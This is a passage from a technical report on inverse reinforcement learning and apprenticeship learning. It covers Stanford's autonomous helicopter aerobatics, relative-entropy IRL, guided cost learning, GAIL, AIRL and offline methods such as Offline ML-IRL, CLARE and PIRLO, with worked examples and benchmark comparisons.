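The bus and route studies relied on stored records. An engineer with a robot can also run further trials to see how the machine responds to actions the demonstrator never took. The engineer still has to learn the demonstrator's preferences from the demonstrations. Between about 2005 and 2017, roboticists developed two ways of combining demonstrations with trials. A group at Stanford estimated the exact path a helicopter pilot was trying to fly, and used trials to learn how to fly it. Other researchers estimated more general reward functions, and used trials to work out how an agent with those preferences would behave.

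### Five imperfect flights, one intended path

The Stanford helicopters were radio-controlled competition models, about 1.4 m long and 5 kg. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) reported the first autonomous flips, rolls and two kinds of funnel. The team wrote out the target path for these manoeuvres by hand, and the flips and rolls stayed at a novice's level. In another manoeuvre, the "tic-toc", the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings like an upside-down pendulum. The method failed completely for the tic-toc because nobody on the team could write down a path that a real helicopter could fly.

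In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) solved this problem by inferring the path from an expert pilot's flights. The pilot, Garett Oku, flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the team kept the best five or so attempts, each of which went wrong in a different way.

The observer can't average the flights second by second. Suppose the pilot flips the helicopter once a second in one flight and once every 1.2 seconds in another. After three seconds the first helicopter is upright and the second is upside down, so their average isn't a useful position. The average path may also be impossible for a helicopter to fly.

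The method instead treats every flight as a noisy copy of one hidden path, the path the pilot intended. Let $z_t$ be the intended state and controls at moment $t$, and let $y^k_j$ be what the instruments recorded at step $j$ of flight $k$. The model is

$$z_{t+1}=f(z_t)+b_t+\text{noise},\qquad y^k_j=z_{\tau^k_j}+d^k_j+\text{noise}$$

The first equation requires the intended path to obey the helicopter's dynamics. The function $f$ is a crude model the team fitted to 20 minutes of general flying, and $b_t$ corrects it at each moment of the manoeuvre. In the second equation, $\tau^k_j$ is the moment of the intended path that the pilot had reached at that step, and $d^k_j$ is a slow drift in position that even experts find hard to prevent.

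The observer knows neither the intended path nor the timing, so the algorithm alternates between them:

1. Start by spacing each flight's steps evenly along the intended path.
2. With the timing fixed, estimate the path that best fits all the flights and the dynamics, using a Kalman smoother, a standard method for combining noisy measurements with a model of motion.
3. Re-estimate how large the various kinds of noise are.
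4. With the path fixed, find the best timing for each flight by dynamic time warping, a technique from speech recognition that stretches or compresses one recording to fit another.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the estimates settle.

The aligned flights also improve the dynamics model. During aggressive manoeuvres, the crude model mispredicted vertical acceleration by up to 3g, mainly because its state left out the air that the helicopter had stirred up. The recorded state was therefore not Markov, since the next state also depended on what the helicopter had done a moment earlier. But each time a helicopter reaches the same point in a manoeuvre, it has been through roughly the same motions, so the air around it should be similar. The team therefore fitted a separate model for each moment $t$, giving data from moment $t'$ the weight $e^{-(t-t')^2/\sigma^2}$, with $\sigma$ between one and two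 seconds. With $\sigma$ at one second, data from one second away gets 37% of full weight and data from two seconds away gets 2%.

The last step is to fly the path. The reward function penalises squared deviations from the target and abrupt changes in the controls. When the dynamics are linear, the best policy for such a reward function can be calculated exactly, so the program approximates the dynamics as linear around the current plan, solves for a better plan, and repeats. In the air, it recalculates the next two seconds of flight 20 times a second. After each autonomous flight, the team adds the data to the dynamics model and tries again. In one airshow, a rapid sequence of different manoeuvres, this cut the typical distance from the target path from 3.29 m to 1.75 m.

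### How the helicopter compared with the pilot

The autonomous flights usually kept closer to the target than the pilot's did. Coates, Abbeel and Ng had already reported in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (2008) that the helicopter outperformed the pilot's demonstrations in every case they tried. The new method also flew the tic-toc successfully on the first attempt. In rolls meant to stay in one place, the spread in position was about 2.3 m, half that of the earlier hand-written method.

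Distance from the target path is weak evidence of improvement, because the target is only an estimate of what the pilot wanted. The better evidence is that the pilot, Oku, agreed the helicopter flew better than he had in his demonstrations. He had also built the team's helicopters, so he wasn't a neutral judge, but the method was meant to infer his intentions.

The improvement depends on the assumption that the pilot's errors differ from flight to flight. If five flights miss the intended position by 2 m in independent directions, their average misses it by only about 0.9 m. If the pilot also flies every loop 1 m too low, the estimated path will be 1 m too low however many flights there are. The team dealt with some errors of this kind by giving the algorithm information that wasn't in the log, such as that a good flip stays in one place and that certain loops should lie in a vertical plane.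 They also kept only the better flights, which relied on somebody's judgement of good flying.

Very little of this is a general estimate of preferences. The engineers set the penalties for leaving the path by hand, and a wide range of penalties worked, probably because the inferred path was so close to one the helicopter could fly. An estimated path doesn't show what the pilot would want in a different manoeuvre, so new goals had to come from the engineers. For "chaos", in which the helicopter flips while spinning about its vertical axis, the pilot demonstrated only the flips and the engineers added a spin of 320 degrees per second. For landings with the engine off, they slowed down the pilot's best demonstration so that it ended without forward speed. All 25 test landings were gentle and caused no damage.

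### Why demonstrations can replace exploration

Learning an unknown transition law usually involves trying actions whose effects are uncertain. The E³ algorithm, for example, directs the agent towards poorly understood states until its model is accurate enough. Exploring this way is dangerous when flying a helicopter. The Stanford team had its first crash when a human pilot jerked the sticks back and forth to explore the limits of the controls, and the rotor head broke apart in mid-air.

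Abbeel and Ng (2005) prove in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* that a learner given demonstrations does not need to explore deliberately. The learner fits a model to the demonstrations, finds the best policy for that model and tries it on the real system. If the policy does about as well as the demonstrator, the learner stops. Otherwise it updates the model with the new data and repeats.

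The proof relies on a bound on how far a wrong model can mislead. Suppose the estimated transition probabilities are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth for some set of states and actions, and a policy has at most probability $\eta$ of leaving that set during an episode of $H$ steps. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the policy's true value and its value in the model differ by at most

$$H^2\varepsilon R_{\max}+\eta H R_{\max}$$

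With 20 steps, $\varepsilon=0.001$, $\eta=0.01$ and a maximum reward of 1, the difference is at most 0.6, compared with a possible total of about 20. After enough demonstrations, the model is accurate wherever the demonstrator usually goes, so it gives the correct value for the demonstrator's policy. The learner's policy is the best one in the model, so its value there is at least as high as the demonstrator's. If it performs clearly worse in reality, it must have visited states where the model is wrong, and the failed trial provides data on those states. The number of such failures before the model is accurate grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

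The demonstrator doesn't have to be good, either. The proof requires an accurate model around at least one good policy, so bad demonstrations are enough if they pass through the states that policy visits.

The guarantee assumes that the reward function is known, so it doesn't cover inferring the agent's preferences. It also ensures only that the policy will be about as good as the demonstrator's, not that it will be the best one. Trials correct the model when it is too optimistic, but not necessarily when it is too pessimistic. In the earlier train example, suppose the traveller always takes the direct train and the observer's model wrongly predicts that the connection on route B usually fails. The best plan in the model is then the direct train. This does as well as the traveller, so the observer stops without trying route B, which is better. An exploring algorithm would try it, at the risk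 of some missed connections.

### Matching features with the least commitment

The second line of work assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. A trajectory $\tau$ is a complete sequence of states and actions, and $f_i^\tau$ is the discounted total of feature $i$ along it, such as the number of times a car leaves the track. If feature $i$ has weight $\theta_i$, the trajectory's total reward is $\sum_i\theta_i f_i^\tau$.

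Two policies with the same average feature totals earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. An observer can therefore do as well as the demonstrator by matching the demonstrator's totals, $\hat f_i$, without knowing the weights. But many distributions over trajectories have these totals. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the one with the highest entropy, the most random, because it adds no further assumptions about the behaviour. Under this distribution, a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Fitting the distribution requires knowing the transition law.

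Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed that requirement. They replace entropy with relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Let $Q(\tau)$ be the probability of a trajectory under some baseline policy, such as choosing actions at random. The task is to find the distribution $P$ that is closest to $Q$ while matching the demonstrator's feature totals:

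$$\min_P\sum_\tau P(\tau)\ln\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Big|\sum_\tau P(\tau)f_i^\tau-\hat f_i\Big|\le\epsilon_i,\quad\sum_\tau P(\tau)=1$$

The tolerances $\epsilon_i$ allow for sampling error in the demonstrations. Give each feature constraint a multiplier $\theta_i$ and the last constraint a multiplier $\eta$. (This $\eta$ has nothing to do with the probability in the previous bound.) Setting the derivative with respect to $P(\tau)$ to zero gives

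$$\ln\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}+1-\sum_i\theta_i f_i^\tau+\eta=0$$

and therefore

$$P(\tau\mid\theta)=\frac{Q(\tau)\,e^{\sum_i\theta_i f_i^\tau}}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_\tau Q(\tau)\,e^{\sum_i\theta_i f_i^\tau}$$

The multipliers are the reward weights. To find them, the observer climbs the function $\sum_i\theta_i\hat f_i-\ln Z(\theta)-\sum_i|\theta_i|\epsilon_i$, whose slope in the direction of $\theta_i$ is

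$$\hat f_i-\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\theta)f_i^\tau-\alpha_i\epsilon_i$$

where $\alpha_i$ is 1 if $\theta_i\ge 0$ and −1 otherwise. Apart from the tolerance, this is the difference between the demonstrator's feature total and the total that the current weights predict.

The prediction still seems to require the transition law, because $Q(\tau)$ is the product of two parts. One part, $D(\tau)$, contains the probabilities of the starting state and of every transition. The other, $U(\tau)$, contains the baseline policy's probabilities of the actions. But suppose the observer runs $N$ trials with some known policy $\pi$. A trajectory turns up in these trials with probability $D(\tau)\pi(\tau)$, where $\pi(\tau)$ is the product of that policy's action probabilities. Importance sampling corrects for the difference between the distribution that produced the trials and the one of interest by weighting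 each trial by the ratio of the two:

$$\frac{D(\tau)\,U(\tau)\,e^{\sum_i\theta_i f_i^\tau}}{D(\tau)\,\pi(\tau)}=\frac{U(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)}\,e^{\sum_i\theta_i f_i^\tau}=w(\tau)$$

The transition probabilities cancel because the same environment produces the trajectories in both cases. The predicted total is then $\sum w(\tau)f_i^\tau/\sum w(\tau)$ over the trials, and dividing by the sum of the weights also removes $Z(\theta)$. The observer needs only the recorded features and the known probabilities of the actions.

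### A worked example with two swings

Ball-in-a-cup is a toy with a ball hanging on a string from a cup, and the player tries to toss the ball into the cup. Suppose a gentle swing catches the ball 20% of the time and a hard swing catches it 60% of the time. The player cares only about catching the ball but swings hard in just 75% of attempts, so they catch it in 50% of attempts overall.

The observer runs ten trials, choosing the swings at random. Five hard swings produce three catches, and five gentle ones produce one. The random policy is also the baseline, so each caught trial has weight $e^\theta$ and each missed trial has weight 1. With the tolerance set to zero, the weights match the player's catch rate if

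$$\frac{4e^\theta}{4e^\theta+6}=0.5$$

This gives $\theta=\ln 1.5=0.41$. If the observer had swung hard in 80% of the trials, weighting each hard swing by $0.5/0.8=0.625$ and each gentle one by $0.5/0.2=2.5$ would correct the imbalance.

Because $\theta$ is positive, the best policy for the estimated reward function is always to swing hard. This policy catches the ball 60% of the time, compared with 50% for both the player and the matched distribution $P$. The improvement comes from solving for the best policy after estimating the reward function, and it is real only if the player's gentle swings were mistakes.

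The example also shows a weakness of the formula. In the reweighted trials, 54% of the swings are hard, but a player who swung hard 54% of the time would catch the ball in only 42% of attempts. The weights favour caught trials even among identical swings, as if the player could control the outcome. A player who chose by softmax with $\beta=1$ and knew the real odds would need a reward of 2.75 per catch, not 0.41, to swing hard that often. The error is harmless with one feature, because only the sign of $\theta$ matters, but with several features it can distort the trade-off between an uncertain catch and a certain drawback such as effort. The discrepancy disappears if every action has a certain outcome. Boularias and colleagues note that Ziebart's formula, which has the same form, was also meant as an approximation.

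### Racing, a grid and real ball-in-a-cup movements

The first test was a simulated car race with 5,100 combinations of position and speed. Attempts to change speed succeeded 90% of the time at low speed but only 20% at high speed. From ten demonstrations, the relative entropy method learned a reward function close to the true one, and the best policy for the learned function was nearly optimal. A maximum-entropy method that first estimated the transition law did equally well, but it had the advantage of being given the possible next states for every action. A simple classifier that copied the action from the nearest demonstrated state needed about 100 demonstrations to reach the optimal policy.

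On a 50-by-50 grid, moves failed 30% of the time and each trial began in a random place. The method that estimated the transition law never learned that the goal was worth reaching, and its average reward was about zero. Boularias and colleagues attribute this to the random starting points, which made the estimated law inaccurate. The relative entropy method learned a good reward function from ten demonstrations and ten random trials.

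In both tests, the experimenters used the true transition law to compute the best policy for each estimated reward function. This made the comparison between reward functions fair, but an observer who didn't know the law would have to learn the policy through additional trials. The tests also don't show whether the method could improve on a flawed driver, since they compared how well the methods recovered a competent driver's goals.

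For ball-in-a-cup, the experimenters recorded 17 human movements with motion capture and used ten successful ones as demonstrations. They altered the other seven slightly so that the ball missed the cup, then used them as starting points for a search in a simulator. With the reward function estimated from 1,000 sampled trajectories, every search ended with the ball in the cup. A rival method that had to relearn a policy for every candidate reward function needed more samples.

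This matched the demonstrations, which were all successful. One of the features was "the ball is in the cup", so the observer had already supplied the most important part of the answer. The method still had to learn that this feature mattered and which of the other 28 helped guide the search towards it.

### Choosing better trials

Random trials are fine on a small grid, but a robot arm moving at random will practically never put a plate in a rack. If no trial comes close to success, reweighting them can't show what success would look like. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, therefore let the trials improve along with the estimate. Their paper works with costs, which are negative rewards. In terms of rewards, the method maximises

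$$\frac1N\sum_{\text{demonstrations}}R_\theta(\tau_i)-\ln\left[\frac1M\sum_{\text{trials}}\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}\right]$$

Here $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the estimated reward of a trajectory and $q(\tau)$ is the probability density with which the current controller produces it. The first term raises the estimated reward of the demonstrator's behaviour, while the second lowers that of trials that score well without support from the demonstrations. After each update, the robot uses simple local models of its dynamics to improve its controller for the new reward function, then runs a few more trials. These trials concentrate where the estimated reward is high, which is where the estimate most needs checking.

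A neural network computes the reward, so nobody has to design features by hand. Because the network has thousands of parameters and could fit a few dozen demonstrations in many ways, Finn and colleagues also assumed that the reward changes smoothly over time and that each demonstration makes steady progress towards its goal. The second assumption is about the demonstrator and would be wrong for someone who backtracks or hesitates.

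Tests of the method used a real two-armed robot, the PR2. People guided its arm by hand through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task. The table shows how often the robot succeeded.

| Task | Relative entropy method | Guided cost learning, controller trained along with the reward | Guided cost learning, new controller trained on the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a plate in a rack | 0% | 100% | 100% |
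| Pouring almonds into a cup | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

A hand-written reward function for the plate had produced a movement so aggressive that it cracked a plate, and learning from demonstrations was clearly better. But the last column is the better test of whether the robot had learned what people wanted. For pouring, the estimated reward function often failed when the robot used it to train a new controller for a new cup position. Finn and colleagues conclude that on hard tasks one can keep the controller and discard the reward function. That is sensible if the goal is only to pour almonds into a cup, but it gives up the main advantage of estimating preferences, which is being able to reuse them.

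### GAIL and the limit on improvement

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why a learner that only needs to imitate should estimate a reward function at all. They proved that if the reward function can take any form, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning produces exactly the demonstrator's occupancy. The combined procedure finds the most random policy whose occupancy equals the demonstrator's. The estimated rewards are the multipliers of that constraint, like prices that adjust until demand equals supply. Since each occupancy belongs to only one policy, the learned policy is the same as the demonstrator's.

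Matching a small sample exactly would be useless, because the learner would have to avoid every state the demonstrator happened not to visit. Their method, GAIL, therefore minimises a smoother measure of the difference between the two occupancies, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It trains a classifier, the discriminator, to distinguish the learner's states and actions from the demonstrator's. If $D(s,a)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state and action came from the learner, the learner receives the reward $-\ln D(s,a)$. The discriminator and the learner take turns to improve, and the learner runs new trials in each round.

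In the two-swing example, this makes a learner that is better than the demonstrator worse. Suppose the learner swings hard 90% of the time and catches the ball in 56% of attempts, compared with the player's 75% and 50%. The best discriminator compares how often the learner and the player make each swing, which gives $D=0.9/(0.9+0.75)=0.55$ for a hard swing and $D=0.1/(0.1+0.25)=0.29$ for a gentle one. The learner therefore gets a reward of 0.61 for swinging hard and 1.25 for swinging gently. It will swing gently more often until it swings hard only 75% of the time and catches the ball in half its attempts. More trials make the copy more exact, and so bring the learner's catch rate closer to the player's.

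The occupancy formula at the start of the report implies that a policy with the same occupancy as the demonstrator's also has the same value, whatever the reward function. GAIL trains a policy to match that occupancy, so the policy can outperform the demonstrator only if the match is imperfect, and an imperfect match can just as well make it perform worse.

An observer who knows something about the preferences can escape this limit. Ho and Ermon describe a family of older methods that look for the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall against the demonstrator across a class of reward functions. If the class contains both a reward function and its opposite, any difference from the demonstrator counts as a shortfall under one of them, so the safest policy is to match the demonstrator. But if the observer knows that catching the ball is good and that nothing else matters, always swinging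 hard is better than the demonstrator under every reward function in the class. MWAL, the game-theoretic algorithm that never exceeded its demonstrator in the maze experiments, can incorporate such knowledge because it allows only non-negative weights. Ho and Ermon regard a narrow class mainly as an obstacle to exact imitation, but it can help an observer who wants to improve on the demonstrator, provided that it contains the true reward function.

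Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrators that had learned from the true rewards. GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, on a scale where a random policy scores zero. On the hardest task, a running humanoid, it equalled the demonstrator with every amount of demonstration data tested, while behaviour cloning never got above 60%. Behaviour cloning needed less data than GAIL on one simple reaching task. GAIL used few demonstrations but many trials, about as many as the demonstrators had needed to learn from the true rewards.

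*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that GAIL isn't fully inverse reinforcement learning, because it doesn't recover the reward function. Once the learner matches the demonstrator, the best discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, so it gives every action the same reward.

### AIRL: getting a reward function back

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2017, keeps the contest but gives the discriminator a special form. Its estimate that a step came from the demonstrator is

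$$\frac{e^{F}}{e^{F}+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad F=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's policy and $s'$ is the next state. When the learner matches the demonstrator, this estimate is ½, so $F$ must equal $\ln\pi(a\mid s)$. These logarithms are the odd-looking reward function that fitted the traveller's log in the train example. AIRL tries to separate them into a reward $g$ and a potential $h$, which absorbs the shaping terms. With $h$ removed, $g$ may still be correct after the environment changes.

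Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ equals the true reward function, up to a constant, if the true rewards depend only on the state, each action has only one possible outcome, and the states are sufficiently connected. The first condition serves a similar purpose to the economists' anchors, and the observer again has to know that it holds. The second excludes the slippery floor, where a single $h(s')$ can't fit several possible next states.

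The policy that AIRL trains alongside the discriminator still copies the demonstrator. To improve on the demonstrator, the observer has to solve for the best policy under $g$, without the randomness. As with the two swings, this helps only if the demonstrator's randomness was a mistake.

These were still among the standard methods in 2026. Rawat and Rust list maximum-entropy and adversarial methods among the ways to handle problems with very many states. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), which studies imitation among several agents, still presents GAIL as matching occupancies. Kang's 2026 lecture note covers AIRL, GAIL and newer alternatives, including methods that estimate preferences from stored data without further trials.

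## Simulated walking robots: estimating preferences from stored data alone

The roboticists in the previous section could always run another trial. When more trials are too dangerous, the observer needs a method that uses only stored data. Researchers usually test such methods on simulated walking robots, whose score is known.

The observer has a few thousand recorded steps by a skilled demonstrator, and perhaps a million transitions (a state, an action and the next state) from policies of mixed quality, without rewards. These transitions show what happens after actions the demonstrator didn't take, but they carry no information about what the demonstrator wants.

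### Fitting a model first, then the preferences

*When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents Offline ML-IRL ("ML" stands for maximum likelihood). Unlike GLADIUS, this method builds a simulator of the environment. Several neural networks learn from the larger dataset to predict the next state, and each outputs a best guess and a spread. The penalty for a state and action, $U(s,a)$, is minus the largest of these spreads, so it is most severe where the predictions are least certain.

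The observer then looks for the reward function $r_\theta$ that makes the demonstrator's actions most probable:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\ln\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that maximises total reward in the simulator when the reward at each step is $r_\theta(s,a)+U(s,a)$ plus the entropy bonus. The entropy bonus makes $\pi_\theta$ a softmax policy. This is essentially Rust's nested search, with neural networks for the rewards and the transition law, and a penalty for uncertainty.

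Solving the whole decision problem for every candidate $\theta$ would take too long, so the algorithm alternates:

1. Improve the policy a little in the simulator, using the current rewards and the penalty.
2. Pick one demonstration, and simulate one trajectory of the current policy.
3. Adjust $\theta$ to raise the total reward of the demonstration and lower that of the simulated trajectory.
4. Repeat from step 1.

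Guided cost learning makes a similar comparison, but with trials on a real robot. Zeng and colleagues prove that their algorithm settles at a point where small changes to $\theta$ no longer help. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that point is the best overall.

The penalty is there because a policy trained in a simulator will exploit the simulator's mistakes. For instance, a network trained only on data from slow walking might predict that a robot leaning far forward would move forward quickly, when in reality it would fall over.

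However, the penalty distorts the estimated rewards, because the likelihood depends only on the sum $r_\theta+U$. If the demonstrator favours an action with a penalty of −0.5, the estimated reward has to be 0.5 higher to explain the choice. A completely flexible reward function would offset the penalty everywhere and leave the policy unchanged. In practice, the penalty works because the demonstrations cover few states, and fitting them doesn't raise the reward elsewhere to compensate. But anyone who reuses the reward function without the penalty could overvalue the demonstrated actions about which the first simulator was least certain.

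### How CLARE weights its data

*CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also trains a set of networks as a simulator and alternates between improving the policy and the rewards, but it builds the caution into the reward update. It gives each recorded step a weight that depends on whether the networks' largest spread is above or below a threshold $u$. Training then pushes the learned policy to visit states and actions in proportion to these weights.

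Suppose the data consist of 5,000 steps by the demonstrator and 5,000 by a mediocre policy, and the networks' uncertainty is low for 4,000 steps of each kind. Without any adjustment, CLARE would train its policy to match the demonstrator's 5,000 steps. With the adjustment, it removes the demonstrator's 1,000 high-uncertainty steps, which make up 20% of the target, and spreads that 20% equally over all 8,000 low-uncertainty steps. CLARE then trains its policy to spend 90% of its time on the demonstrator's low-uncertainty steps and 10% on the mediocre policy's.

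The result depends on the mix of data. If the mediocre policy supplied a million steps instead of 5,000, nearly all of the 20% would be its behaviour. If the networks were uncertain about 90% of the demonstrator's steps, because they had learned mostly from the mediocre policy, nearly 90% of the target would be mediocre behaviour.

Zeng and colleagues argue that when demonstrations are scarce and most other data come from a poor policy, CLARE ends up imitating that policy.

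### Did any policy beat the demonstrator?

Both groups used D4RL, a public collection of datasets for learning from stored data. The table shows results from Zeng and colleagues for three robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, and the half-cheetah, a running robot. Each method had five demonstrations of 1,000 steps. The "medium" transitions come from a moderately skilled policy, and the "medium-replay" transitions are all those recorded while a policy was learning. The "medium-expert" dataset adds transitions from an expert-level policy to the medium ones. Scores are averages over six runs, converted here to percentages of the demonstrator's score.

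| Robot | Transitions | Offline ML-IRL | CLARE | Behaviour cloning | ValueDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | medium | 70 | 86 | 80 | 88 |
| Hopper | medium-replay | 87 | 82 | 80 | 88 |
| Hopper | medium-expert | 95 | 95 | 80 | 88 |
| Half-cheetah | medium | 63 | 7 | 37 | 9 |
| Half-cheetah | medium-replay | 76 | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| Half-cheetah | medium-expert | 92 | 5 | 37 | 9 |
| Walker | medium | 74 | 4 | 43 | 59 |
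| Walker | medium-replay | 74 | 5 | 43 | 59 |
| Walker | medium-expert | 78 | 18 | 43 | 59 |

No method beat the demonstrator. Zeng and colleagues repeated the comparison with one demonstration and with ten, and every average score was again below the demonstrator's. When Yue and colleagues tested CLARE with 10,000 demonstration steps and no other data, its scores ranged from 46% of the demonstrator's (half-cheetah) to 99.6% (walker). They report that it matches the demonstrator given enough data.

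Offline ML-IRL outperformed the policy that generated most of its data. On the half-cheetah, it scored about 7,600 with medium transitions, whereas the medium data average about 4,700. But this isn't an improvement on the demonstrator, because the method wasn't inferring the medium policy's preferences.

The tests left little room for such an improvement. Zeng and colleagues trained their demonstrators on the true reward function with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that adds a bonus for randomness. The demonstrators were therefore very good, and the noise model was roughly correct by design. The method also keeps the bonus in its final policy, so it reproduces the demonstrator's randomness instead of correcting it.

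The tests do show that extra transitions can make up for a shortage of demonstrations. With a single demonstration and the medium-expert data, Offline ML-IRL reached 89% of the demonstrator's score on the half-cheetah, compared with 23% for behaviour cloning. Behaviour cloning and ValueDICE, another imitation method, used only the demonstrations, so they had far less data. On the hopper, ValueDICE reached 98% with ten demonstrations and beat Offline ML-IRL, whichever of the three datasets Offline ML-IRL used.

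CLARE's very low scores are harder to explain. It scored 841 on the half-cheetah, where imitating the medium policy would have scored about 4,700. In Yue and colleagues' test, with equal amounts of demonstrator and medium data, it scored 4,889. Something else must have gone wrong, possibly the choice of settings. Yue and colleagues found that the best threshold $u$ varies between tasks and recommend tuning it. An observer who doesn't know the true reward function and can't run further trials would have no score to tune it by.

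More recent studies use the same benchmark but give the observer different information. In *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026), the observer gets the states but not the actions from one expert episode, plus about a million transitions from random or medium policies. *SR-Reward* (2025) replaces the true rewards in D4RL datasets with learned ones, then runs standard offline reinforcement learning. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) also builds rewards from demonstrations, and its highest total score on the walking tasks is 733. If that total covers the usual nine tasks, the average is about 81, on a scale where D4RL sets an expert's score at 100. *Diffusion Policies with Offline and Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Promoting Physical Activity* (2025) reports that policies trained on inferred rewards did better than those trained on the benchmark's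 own rewards, especially where the benchmark's rewards were sparse. These results can't be ranked against the scores in the table because the demonstrations and datasets differ.

### How model errors become policy errors

To explain the demonstrator's behaviour, the simulator has to be accurate only where the demonstrator goes. Offline ML-IRL maximises a simplified version of the likelihood, and Zeng and colleagues prove that the two differ by at most

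$$\frac{\gamma C_v}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{E}}\left[\left\lVert P(\cdot\mid s,a)-\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\right\rVert_1\right]$$

where $\hat P$ is the estimated transition law, $d^E$ is the demonstrator's occupancy and $C_v$ is a constant that limits the size of the values. With a finite number of states, the number of transitions needed grows with the number of states the demonstrator visits times the number of state-action pairs it visits. States it never visits don't matter. This fits the table, where the medium-expert data gave the best results for every robot.

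A policy that improves on the demonstrator has to do something different, and then the simulator must also be accurate where the new policy goes. Yue and colleagues make this explicit in a bound on how far a learned policy $\pi$ can fall short of the demonstrator:

$$J(\pi^E)-J(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat d^{\pi}}\left[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,\hat P)\right]+2D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\hat d^{\pi},\tilde d^{E})+2D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\tilde d^{E},d^{E})$$

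$J$ is the average reward per step, weighted by occupancy, and lies between −1 and 1. $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The first term measures the simulator's errors at the states and actions that the new policy visits in simulation. The second measures how far the new policy departs from the recorded demonstrations, and the third measures how far those demonstrations are from the demonstrator's long-run behaviour.

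With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor on the first term is 198, so an average model error of 1% allows a shortfall of 1.98, almost the entire range of $J$. The bound also gets worse as the new policy departs from the demonstrator's, even if the new policy is better. We can use it to justify careful imitation, but not to prove that a policy is better than the demonstrator's.

### What stored data can rule out

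Suppose a hopping robot can either crouch or lean forward. Crouching always leads to a hop, which is worth 1. Leaning carries no penalty but leads to a hop only with probability $q$. The demonstrator always crouches, and the observer assumes this is optimal. Could the demonstrator's reward function include a penalty of 0.2 for crouching?

Crouching would then be worth 0.8 in total and leaning would be worth $q$, so the answer is yes if $q$ is at most 0.8. An observer who has never seen a robot lean can't tell whether it is. A reward function with no penalty for crouching fits whatever $q$ is, and one with a penalty of 1.5 never fits.

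Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, generalise this three-way division. They prove that stored data can't determine the feasible reward set if some states and actions are missing from the data, however many records there are. They therefore define two sets that the data can determine, one contained in the true feasible set and one containing it. The sub-feasible set contains the reward functions that fit the demonstrator's behaviour under every transition law consistent with the data, and the super-feasible set contains those that fit under at least one.

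Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm PIRLO accounts for sampling error by considering every transition law within a margin of error around the recorded frequencies. If 30 of 100 recorded leans led to a hop, $q$ is probably between about 0.2 and 0.4. The reward function with a penalty of 0.2 for crouching then changes from "undetermined" to "feasible". The observer can also use PIRLO to check reward functions from other algorithms, which they tried with highway driving data.

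These guarantees need a lot of data. A simpler algorithm, IRLO, estimates the same two sets but doesn't guarantee that the true set lies between its estimates. PIRLO does guarantee this, but doing so adds a term to its data requirement. The term grows with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 64.

Lazzati and colleagues also prove what they call a "bitter lesson" about records that contain only the demonstrator's own actions. With such records, every reward function in the sub-feasible set must give the demonstrator's action at least as high a reward as any alternative in the same state. This is because, for all the observer knows, an untried action leads to exactly the same next states as the demonstrator's action. The two would then differ only in immediate reward, so the demonstrator's action could not have the lower one.

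The observer therefore can't be sure that the demonstrator accepts a lower reward now for a higher one later, although that is often the purpose of a sequence of actions. A reward function that favours the demonstrator's action at every step is little better than a copy of the policy. Records of other actions can solve this problem, which is a good reason to collect the mixed-quality data.

*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) takes another approach, describing the set of candidate reward functions with linear inequalities. The set therefore has flat sides, and finding a particular reward function in it is easier than in the curved sets that some other methods produce.

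### How much data the observer needs

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, find that with stored data it is not much harder. Their algorithm estimates a whole family of reward functions at once. For $S$ states, episodes of $H$ steps and an error of at most $\varepsilon$, it needs a number of episodes that grows in the worst case as

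$$\frac{H^4S^2C^{\star}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that every algorithm needs at least on the order of $H^2SC^{\star}\min(S,A)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes in some problems, where $A$ is the number of actions.

The coverage coefficient $C^{\star}$ compares how often the policy of interest visits each state-action pair with how often that pair appears in the stored data, averaged over states and time steps. If the policy takes an action half the time and the data contain it 1% of the time, that action contributes a ratio of 50. If the data never contain it, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies. When the demonstrator supplies all the data, $C^{\star}$ can be set to 1 for the demonstrator's own policy, but a better policy may have a much higher or infinite coefficient.

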